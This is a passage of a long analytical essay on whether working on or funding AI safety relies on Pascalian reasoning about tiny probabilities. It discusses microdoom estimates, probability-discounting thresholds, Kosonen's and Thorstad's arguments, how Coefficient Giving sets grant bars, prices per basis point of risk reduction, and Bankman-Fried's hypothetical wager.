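These results follow almost entirely from the assumptions. Each model starts with a guess about how much the whole field achieves or could achieve, then divides it among the workers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety that year. Using that number instead of 350 lowers the first model's result from 49 microdooms to about 16. None of the models accounts for the possibility that the work does harm. One of Thornley's readers pointed out that most people in the field think some respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. If a career had a 49 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 40 in a million chance of causing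 one, its net contribution would be 9 in a million.

One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion cited a model like these for the view that a typical person in AI safety reduces the risk by roughly 50 in a million or less, and called devoting a career to it "pretty Pascalian". This person wouldn't give their life to a religion for the same chance of winning infinite bliss for others. Somebody replied that 50 in a million is 1 in 20,000, and that people don't use the word "Pascalian" for voting, fighting in a war, or playing a lottery with those odds when the tickets are worth more than they cost. The first participant answered that it depends on how much one gives up. Voting takes an hour or so, and working on nuclear policy among many other things seemed fine to them, but spending a whole career on it seemed Pascalian too. If the label depends on the sacrifice as well as the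 odds, no single probability could separate acceptable long shots from the rest.

In a note added to *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky explains that his refusal to multiply tiny probabilities by large payoffs applies to "large-scale projects and lines of historical probability", not to individuals. If he applied his line at 1 in 10,000 to individuals, it would also rule out such a career. He argues that if Friendly AI has a serious chance of saving the world, humanity should put a lot of effort into it, and each person should do more if nobody else is doing so. A donor choosing between two projects still has to estimate what the next dollar adds to each. Yudkowsky would measure this by the change in the probability that the world turns out well, rather than by the number of lives saved. The average extra dollar raises that probability very little, but he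 thinks that is unavoidable when a large effort can only succeed or fail.

This seems right about how large efforts work, but not every contribution to a promising project is worthwhile. Someone who puts up a poster about AI risk in an empty building contributes to the same effort as a good researcher. If the effort has a 7% chance of success, the poster's share of that chance could still be one in a quadrillion. Yudkowsky's clarification therefore also needs the condition that the contribution does roughly as much as others of its size. Average figures don't guarantee this, because the 10,001st worker may add much less than the first 10,000 did on average.

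The clarification explains why a small share of a promising project isn't a Pascal's wager, and how to compare that project with another that aims to save the world. It doesn't explain how to choose between AI safety and something else, such as malaria nets.

But Kosonen describes a contrast that supports Yudkowsky. If a googolplex of people, an unimaginably large number, each paid Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them would get the promised reward would still be tiny, because they would all lose if the mugger had no magical powers. Small chances add up only if the attempts can succeed separately or as parts of one effort. AI safety work is probably somewhere between these cases. Researchers can try different methods, so one may succeed where another fails, but they will all fail if the problem is insoluble or if no company adopts their solutions.

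### What a threshold permits one person and a group

Since small contributions can add up, a threshold can give opposite answers depending on whether one applies it to a person or to a group. In the example of 10,000 workers, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 gives these results:

| People deciding together | Combined cut in the risk | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | No |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | Just |
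| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Yes |

Each worker acting alone should therefore do something else, while a foundation that could hire all 10,000 should hire them. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, found it weird that, under a single rule, one person should avoid a project but 100 people considering it should go ahead. He compared work on existential risk with volunteering for a US presidential campaign. He put a volunteer's chance of changing the result between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and had never heard anyone reject campaigning just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

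In 2012, Wiblin guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to preventing a major global catastrophe would have odds only ten or a hundred times worse than the volunteer's, or between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1 billion. His 2015 example of what someone in AI safety might believe implies odds of about 1 in 17,000 for each researcher, about sixty times better than even the most optimistic end of his 2012 range. The two figures don't describe quite the same thing, but the gap shows how loose these estimates are.

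Voting shows why a fixed probability threshold is awkward. Lewis cites work that puts a voter's chance of deciding an election between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. A larger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely, but the result also affects more people. A 1 in 1 million chance of helping a million people has the same expected benefit as a 1 in 100 million chance of helping 100 million. One of Lewis's readers concluded that voting doesn't stop being worthwhile at any size of electorate. Under a threshold of one in a million, people in a small country could have a good reason to vote that people in a large country lacked, even if each vote did equal expected good.

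The comparison is imperfect, because a vote can do some good without deciding the election. It changes the margin, which politicians notice, and it helps maintain a system that works only if most people take part. AI safety research may also have other uses, but a contribution that doesn't change whether humanity survives has missed its main aim. Voting also takes much less time and effort than a career.

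Lewis notes that a pilot who skips refresher training or the pre-flight briefing will very probably land safely anyway, and that one careless building inspection seldom causes a collapse. As an invented example, suppose that each briefing cuts the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 100 million. If pilots ignored chances below one in a million, they would never give the briefing, and airlines should expect one more fatal crash for every 100 million flights. Lewis thinks work on existential risk should be similarly unheroic, because a system that needs a single saviour has already failed. People working on AI risk can't rely on repetition as airlines do, but they would make the same mistake as the pilots if they ignored small chances of preventing a disaster.

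Kosonen turns this problem into an objection to probability discounting in general. In one of her cases, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Firing costs a little. There are three possibilities for each operator:

| | The asteroid hits whatever you do | Your shot makes the difference | The asteroid misses whatever you do |
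|---|---|---|---|
| You fire | Collision, small cost | No collision, small cost | No collision, small cost |
| You do nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

An operator who ignores the middle column because it is so improbable will do nothing, since doing nothing is better in the other two columns. If every operator reasons this way, the asteroid hits. Derek Parfit called cases like this Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better by the theory's own standard but together they do worse.

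Kosonen argues that to avoid such dilemmas, people who discount small probabilities must consider what others can do and ask whether the group has a real chance of making a difference. They could do this by setting a threshold so low that the dilemmas don't arise, or by evaluating everyone's choices together. She thinks neither approach lets them dismiss work on AI, because she regards Greaves and MacAskill's probability of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of spending as large enough to count. If people reject this collective view, discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid, and she takes that as a reason to reject discounting itself. She concludes that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism either way.

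Her second step is less secure than the first. Every theory of small probabilities has some unattractive consequence, so a moderate could accept that discounting sometimes leaves groups worse off and still prefer it to fanaticism. But the problem is serious for Barrett, because his difference-making discounting closely resembles a rule that Kosonen says her argument applies to.

A related rule, which ignores any improbable scenario in which one's act matters, can even prefer an option that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse. In Kosonen's example, humanity will last one billion years unless a space programme succeeds, and the threshold is just above 2%. Both programmes cost the same:

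| Event | Probability | Lifespan with Programme 1 | Lifespan with Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is better than Programme 2 if event B happens and equally good otherwise. But Programme 1 has only a 2% chance of producing the five-billion-year future, so the rule ignores events B and C when evaluating it. For Programme 2, the rule ignores only C and counts the two billion years in B. The rule therefore ranks Programme 2 higher.

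One difficulty for the collective view is deciding who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes children, future generations or intelligent aliens. If the group is large enough, almost no probability would be small enough to ignore, but if it is smaller, the people left out could end up in an Each-We Dilemma with its members. The view also makes an operator's duty to fire depend on whether distant strangers face the same choice, even if nothing they do affects the operator's chance of hitting the asteroid.

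A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made the more basic objection that the group's probability describes an option no individual has, because one person can't make the others act. Someone who judges acts purely by how much good they do would then have no reason to consider that probability. Kosonen mentions several possible reasons to consider it. Groups might have duties that their members share, or people might have to follow the rules that would work best if everyone accepted them. Evidential decision theory offers another reason, because if the operators think alike, one operator's decision to fire is evidence that the others will fire too. This reason applies only to the extent that they do think alike, and people deciding whether to work on AI may not.

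The difficulty never arises for someone who simply maximises expected value, because they give the one-in-a-million chance its full weight and compare it with what else they could do. The comparison between individuals and groups is therefore a good objection to using a threshold, but it doesn't show that AI safety is the best use of anyone's time.

### The probability of a vast future

Critics who accept that the danger and the group's influence are both substantial can still object to relying on the small probability that septillions of people will exist in the future. They can also argue that a high risk of extinction makes that probability smaller.

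Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates how much less a given cut in this century's extinction risk is worth when the risk is high in every century. Its simplest model, taken from Ord, assumes that every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century secures five centuries' worth of value on average, including this one. If the risk is 2%, it secures fifty. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a twentieth of a century's value in the first case and half a century's value in the second.

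A pessimist might reply that a high risk is easier to reduce, so it would be fairer to compare cuts of the same proportion. Thorstad also calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, including in cases where later centuries are better than this one. The values below are in multiples of the present century's value:

| How the value of later centuries grows | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
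|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

If each period of the future is equally valuable, a given proportional cut in risk has the same value whether risk is high or low, but if the future improves over time, the cut is much less valuable when risk is high. Thorstad's title refers to this result, which undermines the idea that high estimates of extinction risk automatically strengthen the case for astronomical stakes.

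This depends on the danger continuing, though. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century, mostly from AI, and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century would then secure about 1,000 centuries' worth of value, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth ten centuries, 200 times as much as with a constant 20% risk. Thorstad calls the idea that risk is high now but will fall sharply the time of perils hypothesis, and thinks it has little support. Kosonen gives the development of advanced AI as an example of a dangerous moment that much safer centuries might follow. Advocates who rely on an enormous future therefore have to explain why humanity would be safe afterwards, and a high p(doom) is not a reason to expect that.

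Some longtermists reply that a very long future isn't improbable. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If that is right, they can appeal to a long future without relying on a tiny probability. But a billion years on Earth would contain about 10¹⁷ lives, and Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives requires much more than survival.

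*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* does use tiny probabilities. It gives Bostrom's figure a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected people, and calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would still create 10²⁸ extra lives. The probability that this cut secures the vast future is 1 in 10²⁴, about 500 million times smaller than Monton's threshold. A commenter on Wiblin's 2015 post quoted a *New Yorker* profile in which Bostrom reasons similarly, starting from a 1% chance of trillions of digital minds and cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent. Wiblin replied that Bostrom probably thinks a collective effort on AI safety has a better than 1% chance of success. That may be true, but the arithmetic in the profile is meant to work even if the chance is far lower, which is what the critics object to.

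AI safety work can beat the best present-day charities even if humanity's future is of ordinary length. Kosonen imagines a donor with $10,000 who can either save about 2.5 lives by paying for bed nets or cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. That cut saves 0.8 of the people now alive in expectation, so bed nets save more if only present people count. If future people count equally, AI safety saves more once the expected number of them is above 25 billion. Kosonen calculates that reaching this number would require an expected lifespan for humanity of only 265 years, which is compatible with a constant extinction risk of about 31% per century. The argument doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds, but it does require the donor to take a 1 in 10 billion chance seriously.

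The probability that the future will be vast matters most for the claim that reducing existential risk outweighs everything else, so that even a tiny reduction is worth almost any sacrifice. It matters much less to someone who wants to leave a decent world to the next few generations, and not at all to someone who cares only about people alive today.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify much more government spending on prevention even if future generations didn't matter. They combine Ord's 10% risk for AI with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which gives a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion, so an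 average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley also think that a democracy can't act on the argument from a vast future. Governments that followed it would impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and most voters don't care enough about the existence of future generations to accept that. Their own argument depends on disputed estimates of the risks, and the AI estimate is the most speculative. But it doesn't rely on a tiny probability, since governments can affect risks of this size and the people they would save already exist.

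The case for individuals to choose AI safety for the sake of people alive today is less certain. The *Microdooms* post says that AI safety is probably much better than GiveWell's recommended charities at saving people now alive. One reader replied that GiveWell doesn't take such estimates literally even in global health, where it is much easier to check whether a programme worked. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound implies a cost of about $12,500 per present life saved, around three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. If each of the 10,000 careers in the earlier example cost $4 million, the cost would be $500 per life, about an eighth of the bed net figure. Whether someone who cares only about people alive today should choose AI safety depends on how much a career or a donation reduces the risk, and these two estimates of the reduction differ by a factor of 25.

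## How funders of AI risk work treat small probabilities

Foundations that pay for AI safety research also have to decide how much to spend on malaria, farm animals and other causes. Their estimates of an extra dollar's effect on AI risk are often tiny probabilities. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its staff have explained how far they are willing to follow expected value, and readers can partly check those statements against its grants.

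### Limiting the budget, not the odds

Since 2016, Coefficient Giving has divided its money between several "worldviews", broad sets of assumptions about what matters morally and how a funder can make a difference. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four. One focuses on the health and wellbeing of people alive now, another includes animals, and a third backs scientific and technological progress. The fourth, which covers AI risk, aims to prevent "low-probability but high-impact events". That wording is closer to how critics describe AI safety than to how MIRI does, although a funder might well call a 10% risk low.

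Coefficient Giving generally divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that this will fail to maximise its impact by any single standard. Maximising expected value would mean estimating how much good each worldview offers, multiplying that by the probability that the worldview is right, and funding whichever scored highest. Coefficient Giving declines to do this because it doubts that the worldviews share a common scale, a position it admits is controversial in philosophy. If there is no common scale, Beckstead and Thomas's argument that even slight credence in fanaticism can commit someone to acting like a fanatic doesn't apply, because it requires comparing the stakes of different theories.

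Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the funder's policy in an early 2021 podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The podcast was produced by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. Cotra compared following philosophical arguments to riding a "train going to crazy town". She said colleagues who worked on present-day problems got off before the stop where reducing existential risk is all that matters, while those on the longtermist side stayed on.

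Cotra said that, on the longtermist view, the future is perhaps 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, so even a "lottery ticket" chance of helping it will nearly always beat spending on people today, such as buying malaria nets. At the bottom of that range, a 1 in a billion chance of securing the future is worth ten times everything at stake in the present. Open Philanthropy's protection against fanaticism was therefore a limit on the longtermist side's budget, and Cotra mentioned no minimum probability that side required before acting.

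The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether anyone at Open Philanthropy argued for being fanatical. He meant going all in on one worldview, which is looser than Wilkinson's definition. Cotra didn't think anyone did, but wasn't sure. She guessed that the most longtermist staff would give longtermism at most about twice the share that the least longtermist staff would.

Cotra had once been more willing to commit fully to this reasoning. She changed her mind after following it to arguments that we may be living in a simulation and that our early place in history suggests humanity won't last long. She reached no firm conclusion about either argument, but she had ended up in "a place weirder than I am comfortable with", and she became more sympathetic to colleagues who had felt the same discomfort one step earlier in the reasoning. Her discomfort is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain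 where the reasoning goes wrong.

Cotra also suggested dividing perhaps a quarter of the money according to an imagined bargain, in which representatives of the worldviews agree on how to share it before learning what the world is like. If the biggest existential risk then turned out to be an asteroid with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone, she thought it would seem unfair for the longtermists to keep a third of the money. They would have agreed to give it up in such a safe world in return for more in a dangerous one. Under this bargain, longtermists get a large budget only if there is a substantial danger or an unusually good chance to reduce it.

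The same bargain can produce fanatical results if it is made early enough. A longtermist bargaining before the universe began would trade away influence in almost every possible universe for more influence in the largest ones. Cotra compared this to the St Petersburg gamble and wanted only part of the quarter to follow this version of the bargain.

When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy was moving from three large budgets towards ten or twenty smaller ones. Staff would estimate what each achieved per dollar, then argue about concerns that the estimate left out, such as poor feedback, a risk of self-delusion, or "feeling more like a Pascal's mugging". Improving vaccine manufacturing raised less concern than paying unproven people to get machine learning degrees in the hope that they would do AI safety research. Cotra said that staff felt more comfortable with projects that raised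 these concerns when the estimated returns were higher. So a resemblance to Pascal's mugging counted against a project, but a high enough estimate could make up for it.

### Backing projects that will probably fail

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats two $1 million grants as equally promising if one is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Ten years ago, Open Philanthropy was already willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail". It argued that a few enormous successes, such as the research that led to the Green Revolution in agriculture, can make up for many failures.

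Coefficient Giving takes the same approach in its minimum standard for grants, which its *Cost-Effectiveness* explains mainly for global health. Each dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is roughly equivalent to a year of healthy life for every $50. A grant with a near-certain return of 3,000 times meets the standard, as does one with a 10% chance of returning 30,000 times.

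In a worked example, staff consider spending $350,000 on a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators would have to validate the scanner, use it, and then get lead out of the paint being sold. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps by the benefit gives about 23,000 expected years of healthy life, at roughly $15 each.

This method doesn't rule out bets with a very small chance of success, but the examples are far from Pascalian. A 10% chance of success is a million times larger than a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. A funder can also make many 10% bets. If it made 100 independent ones, the chance that all of them would fail is about 1 in 38,000. By contrast, if a funder made a thousand grants that each had a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, there would still be a 99.99% chance that none of them prevented it.

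Coefficient Giving adds conditions that count against extreme long shots. It suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, so it may prefer the safer of two grants even when the riskier one has a higher estimated value. It doesn't fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like, and it wants the worst plausible outcome to be acceptable. These conditions resemble Brennan's and Karnofsky's doubts about speculative estimates, but a project with a well-supported 1 in 10 million chance of success could still meet them.

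### The price of a basis point

Funders of existential risk work can't count the catastrophes they have prevented, so some people compare projects by what it costs to lower the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. In November 2021, a forum user called Linch asked how high that price should go in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*. The replies were personal guesses, not any funder's official policy.

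Linch was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point if the estimate was "resilient", meaning roughly that it would stand up to further scrutiny. The table gives Linch's other figures and one derived from Cotra's interview. The last column assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today.

| Price per basis point | Source of the figure | Chance that $1 million prevents the catastrophe | Expected present lives saved by $1 million |
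|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Linch would pay this | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| $300 million | Linch leans towards paying this if the grant is urgent | 1 in 3 million | about 2,700 |
| $1 billion | Linch leans slightly against paying this yet | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| $10 billion | Linch would not pay far more than this | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| $20 billion | Cotra's estimate for faster vaccines | 1 in 200 million | 40 |

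At $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction, a $1 million grant buys a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. In expectation, it saves 800 people now alive, at $1,250 each. The best present-day charities would almost certainly save about 250 people for the same money. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for AI spending, a 1 in 100,000 chance for $1 billion, is equivalent to $10 billion per basis point.

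Coefficient Giving's standard for global health can also be converted into a price. If each person saved had 40 more years of healthy life, then at $50 per year, saving them would be worth $2,000. A basis point represents 800,000 people, so the standard would justify paying up to $1.6 billion per basis point without counting future generations. A funder that pays $1 billion or less per basis point can therefore justify the grant without assuming a vast future, but it still has to give full weight to a 1 in 10 million chance.

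People had little evidence for their figures. One participant, for example, imagined effective altruists losing $2 billion of an assumed $50 billion, and guessed that this would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years from 10% to 10.13%. That works out at $154 million per basis point.

Another calculation started from Benjamin Todd's opinion of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, including from AI. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, expected its grants to do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as those of a similar fund for global health. Saving 800,000 lives at $4,250 each would cost $3.4 billion, so by his estimate the fund could do as much good with $34 million to $340 million. The participant called this "a wrong method" because it assumes the fund's cost-effectiveness and works backwards.

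Linch reported that one of the fund's grantmakers had given similar figures in conversation. Someone else began at $50 million, then asked themselves whether they would take $100 million away from longtermist organisations in exchange for one basis point of risk reduction. They wouldn't, so they lowered their figure to about $25 million of well-directed funding. In September 2022 Linch added a warning that the original estimates were off the cuff, and worried about people basing large decisions on them. By then Linch thought there were more reasons to believe the estimates understated the cost of reducing the risk than to believe they overstated it.

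The $20 billion figure comes instead from Cotra's estimate that a programme to develop vaccines and antivirals faster would cost $200 trillion per "world saved". Nobody proposed to spend that much, but at this rate $2 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the world. She reasoned that humanity will eventually learn to stop new pathogens quickly, and that more funding could bring that day forward by several months or a year. The benefit is avoiding whatever existential risk pandemics would have posed in that period.

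Linch at first took this for Open Philanthropy's bar, and was confused because its grants seemed to buy far more risk reduction per dollar. Another participant in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* pointed out that Cotra had meant it as a conservative example. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the longtermist side could spend a very large sum on something reasonable, and Cotra thought work on AI was more cost-effective.

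Somebody asked Linch whether the same price per basis point applied to a purchase as small as $100,000 for a 1 in 10 million reduction in risk. Linch said yes, but didn't know how anyone could get a robust estimate of such a small effect. Linch's best example was a project that removed a tenth of the asteroid risk, which Toby Ord puts at 1 in 1 million this century. If it cost $100,000 and had negligible downsides, Linch would consider it a pretty good deal. A price per basis point thus sets no minimum for the baseline risk or for the difference a grant makes, so a funder who rejects Pascalian reasoning would have to add one.

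A large budget improves the odds, though perhaps by less than expected. At $1 billion per basis point, a funder that spent $500 million a year for ten years would cut the risk by five basis points, or 1 in 2,000. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take up a long-term project at those odds. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the price is for the least cost-effective grant a funder will accept, so its average grant should do better. The funder also contributes to a wider effort, and Yudkowsky would judge the odds of that effort as a whole.

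### Projects for a fanatic

A fanatical funder would have stranger options to consider, some of which a critic listed on the Effective Altruism Forum as a reason to reject fanaticism. For example, some simple versions of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics imply that certain events split the universe in two, which might double the value in it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that this is right and that people can cause extra splits. If so, a thousand splits in a row would multiply all value by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Multiplying by the 1 in 10¹⁸ chance gives an expected value of about 10²⁸³ times everything of value in the world now.

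The critic also suggested saving souls. If a religion that promises an eternal afterlife has any chance of being true, converting one person could outweigh all the ordinary good anyone has ever done. The critic's third proposal was to fund research into other absurd possibilities, since hardly anyone looks for ways to create enormous value at odds far below one in a trillion. The critic was fairly confident that fanatics should do one of these three things and "certainly not anything mainstream EAs are currently doing".

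One reader objected that splitting happens whatever people do, so nobody can cause more of it. A fanatic could answer that there is some small chance this is wrong. Another reader objected more convincingly that a fanatic should look for the most likely route to an enormous payoff. If creating new universes is possible, a stable and much more advanced civilisation would be far more likely to do it than we are now. A fanatic might therefore fund AI safety first, so that humanity survives long enough to investigate such possibilities.

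AI safety grants are poor evidence against fanaticism. Spending on sure and modest benefits is better evidence, because a fanatic who believed there was even a small chance of an enormous payoff elsewhere would find such spending hard to justify.

Coefficient Giving's examples of bold grants are also much more ordinary than the critic's projects. They include machine learning for protein design, campaigns to allow more housing, and pressure on food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Each looked unlikely to many people at the time, but none required a new theory of the universe. Coefficient Giving's rule that grantees should have clear goals and legible outputs would probably exclude the search for absurd possibilities.

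### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. Over $400 million went to improving the lives of people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). If both totals count grants in the same way, that is about two-fifths of the money. The rest includes work on other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, as well as AI.

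Spending on global health has since grown. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell. Coefficient Giving later raised this to $1 billion, in what it called a "one-off surge". Most of the grants GiveWell made in 2025 supported malaria prevention and treatment (GiveWell 2026). When it announced the original commitment, GiveWell explained that in November it had set its funding threshold at eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark.

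At about $4,000 per life, $1 billion would save around 250,000 people. If the same money reduced existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), it would save 800,000 of the people now alive in expectation. It would also save 10 billion future lives in expectation, using the 100 trillion expected future lives in Thornley's example. Anyone who maximised expected value and believed these figures would have spent the money on reducing existential risk, whether or not they counted future people.

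Coefficient Giving may not believe that another $1 billion would buy a basis point. Cotra said in 2021 that the longtermist side was finding substantially fewer grants than it wanted because the fields it supported were so small. But she added that longtermists could always save their money until they found something to fund. A shortage of good projects might explain why a fanatical funder would save its money, but not why it would give the money to malaria programmes.

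The funding of AI risk work fits a rejection of Pascalian reasoning fairly well, at least if that means funding only work on substantial dangers. In 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10%, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra called this an important plank in the case for giving AI so much attention. Before expanding its giving, Open Philanthropy had her re-examine the question, and she estimated a 12–15% probability by 2036. A funder willing to act on any probability would have had less need for these estimates, although the timing also affects which projects are worth funding. Both estimates are for the arrival of transformative AI, and the probability that it causes a catastrophe is lower.

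Rejecting Pascalian reasoning explains the rest of the pattern less well. Coefficient Giving's main stated reason for dividing its money is uncertainty about values, not distrust of small probabilities, and Cotra described colleagues who would fund projects that felt like a mugging if the estimates were good enough. The totals fit the organisation's stated policy of pursuing expected value within each worldview without letting any single worldview take all the money.

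### Sam Bankman-Fried's double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly one of the largest funders of longtermist work, including AI safety. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him and proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. After some caveats about whether a second Earth would double the value, Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical. Cowen objected that someone who kept playing would end up with nothing, and Bankman-Fried answered that they might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

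Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value will always play again.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is, in Earths | Expected value, in Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.4 in 1 million | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

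After twenty rounds, the world is almost certainly gone, and the expected value is only about 1.5 times what it was at the start. These rounds work like the devil's offers to the person on their deathbed, except that the chance of winning falls faster. Each round is a gamble at about even odds, but accepting all twenty means staking everything on roughly a one-in-a-million chance.

A fanatic can still refuse to play if they think that 2% more in expectation is too little to risk the Earth for. Playing every round requires the stronger view that only expected value matters. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold could stop the game only if the player considered the whole series in advance, because each round on its own offers a 51% chance of winning. A cap on value would eventually stop it, because once the world is worth more than 51% of the maximum, nobody should risk it for a 51% chance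 of a better one.

Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropists can take big risks because there is "no philanthropic equivalent to going bankrupt". That is reasonable for a foundation that spreads its money over many grants, since the failure of one leaves the others untouched. Cowen's game is very different from this hits-based giving because the player stakes everything on every round, and one loss ends the game. A gambler who was offered the same odds with money and wanted it to grow over many rounds would stake only 2% of it each time.

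FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The staff of its philanthropic fund resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, so Bankman-Fried did face a philanthropic equivalent of bankruptcy. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year. His answers to Cowen show that a major funder of AI safety was willing, at least in a hypothetical case, to follow expected value to a point that Cotra and her colleagues avoided, but they don't establish that he committed the fraud because of his views on risk.

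### The same grant for different reasons

Grant records show what funders support but reveal little about their reasons. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky asked whether preventing an existential catastrophe is like preventing 7 billion premature deaths or many trillions. He said that nobody knows which number to use, and that changing it can move all of the money from one cause to another. But a grant that looks good with the smaller number will also look good with the larger one. At $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction, a $1 million grant for AI safety saves 800 present lives in expectation, or about 10 million lives if Thornley's future lives are included. Both figures are higher than the 250 lives that the best health charities would save with the same money.

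Advice in the field can appeal both to the size of the future and to the risk to people alive today. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, imagines a million future generations and concludes that problems affecting the future are potentially the largest of all. He also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a chance of over 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 1% is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, without counting future people. Todd mentions Neel Nanda, who was sceptical about longtermism but decided that advanced AI posed a real risk to people today. Nanda now leads a research team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, a job that a longtermist could also have taken.

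The price a funder pays for a basis point doesn't show how much it values the future, either. One participant in Linch's discussion assumed that 10 billion people would be alive at any time and that a year of life was worth $10,000. If each year is worth 3% less than the one before, a basis point of the whole future is worth $333 billion. If each year is worth only 0.01% less, a basis point is worth $100 trillion. Both sums are far more than any foundation has, so funders with either view would pay for the cheapest reductions in risk they could find until their money ran out.

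Grants at much higher prices would be better evidence of how funders reason. At $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction, $1 million saves the lives of about 40 people alive today in expectation, far fewer than bed nets would. A funder who knew this and still paid would have to be counting future generations, or some other benefit such as protection against ordinary epidemics. Funders' responses to a lower risk estimate would also be informative. If researchers came to believe that AI had only a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, a funder who relied on a high baseline risk should stop paying for the work. Under Cotra's bargain, the longtermists would give up much of their budget, while a fanatic might continue as before.

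## Whether the movement contradicts itself

Critics who say the AI risk movement contradicts itself about tiny probabilities may mean any of four things, and each would need different evidence.

| Charge | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| One person holds both views | Someone says that tiny chances can't justify large sacrifices, then recommends a sacrifice that only a tiny chance could justify |
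| The group holds both views | Some members reject Pascalian reasoning and others use it |
| Advocates use one argument in public and another in private | The same people talk about a high risk to outsiders and about a tiny chance of a vast future to colleagues or donors |
| Advocates wouldn't change course if their probabilities fell | Someone's estimate falls a long way, and they carry on with a new justification |

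The charge that the movement as a whole contradicts itself is the easiest to prove but the least serious, since its members may disagree with each other. The other charges concern particular people and their reasons, which are much harder to observe.

### Who accepts Pascalian arguments?

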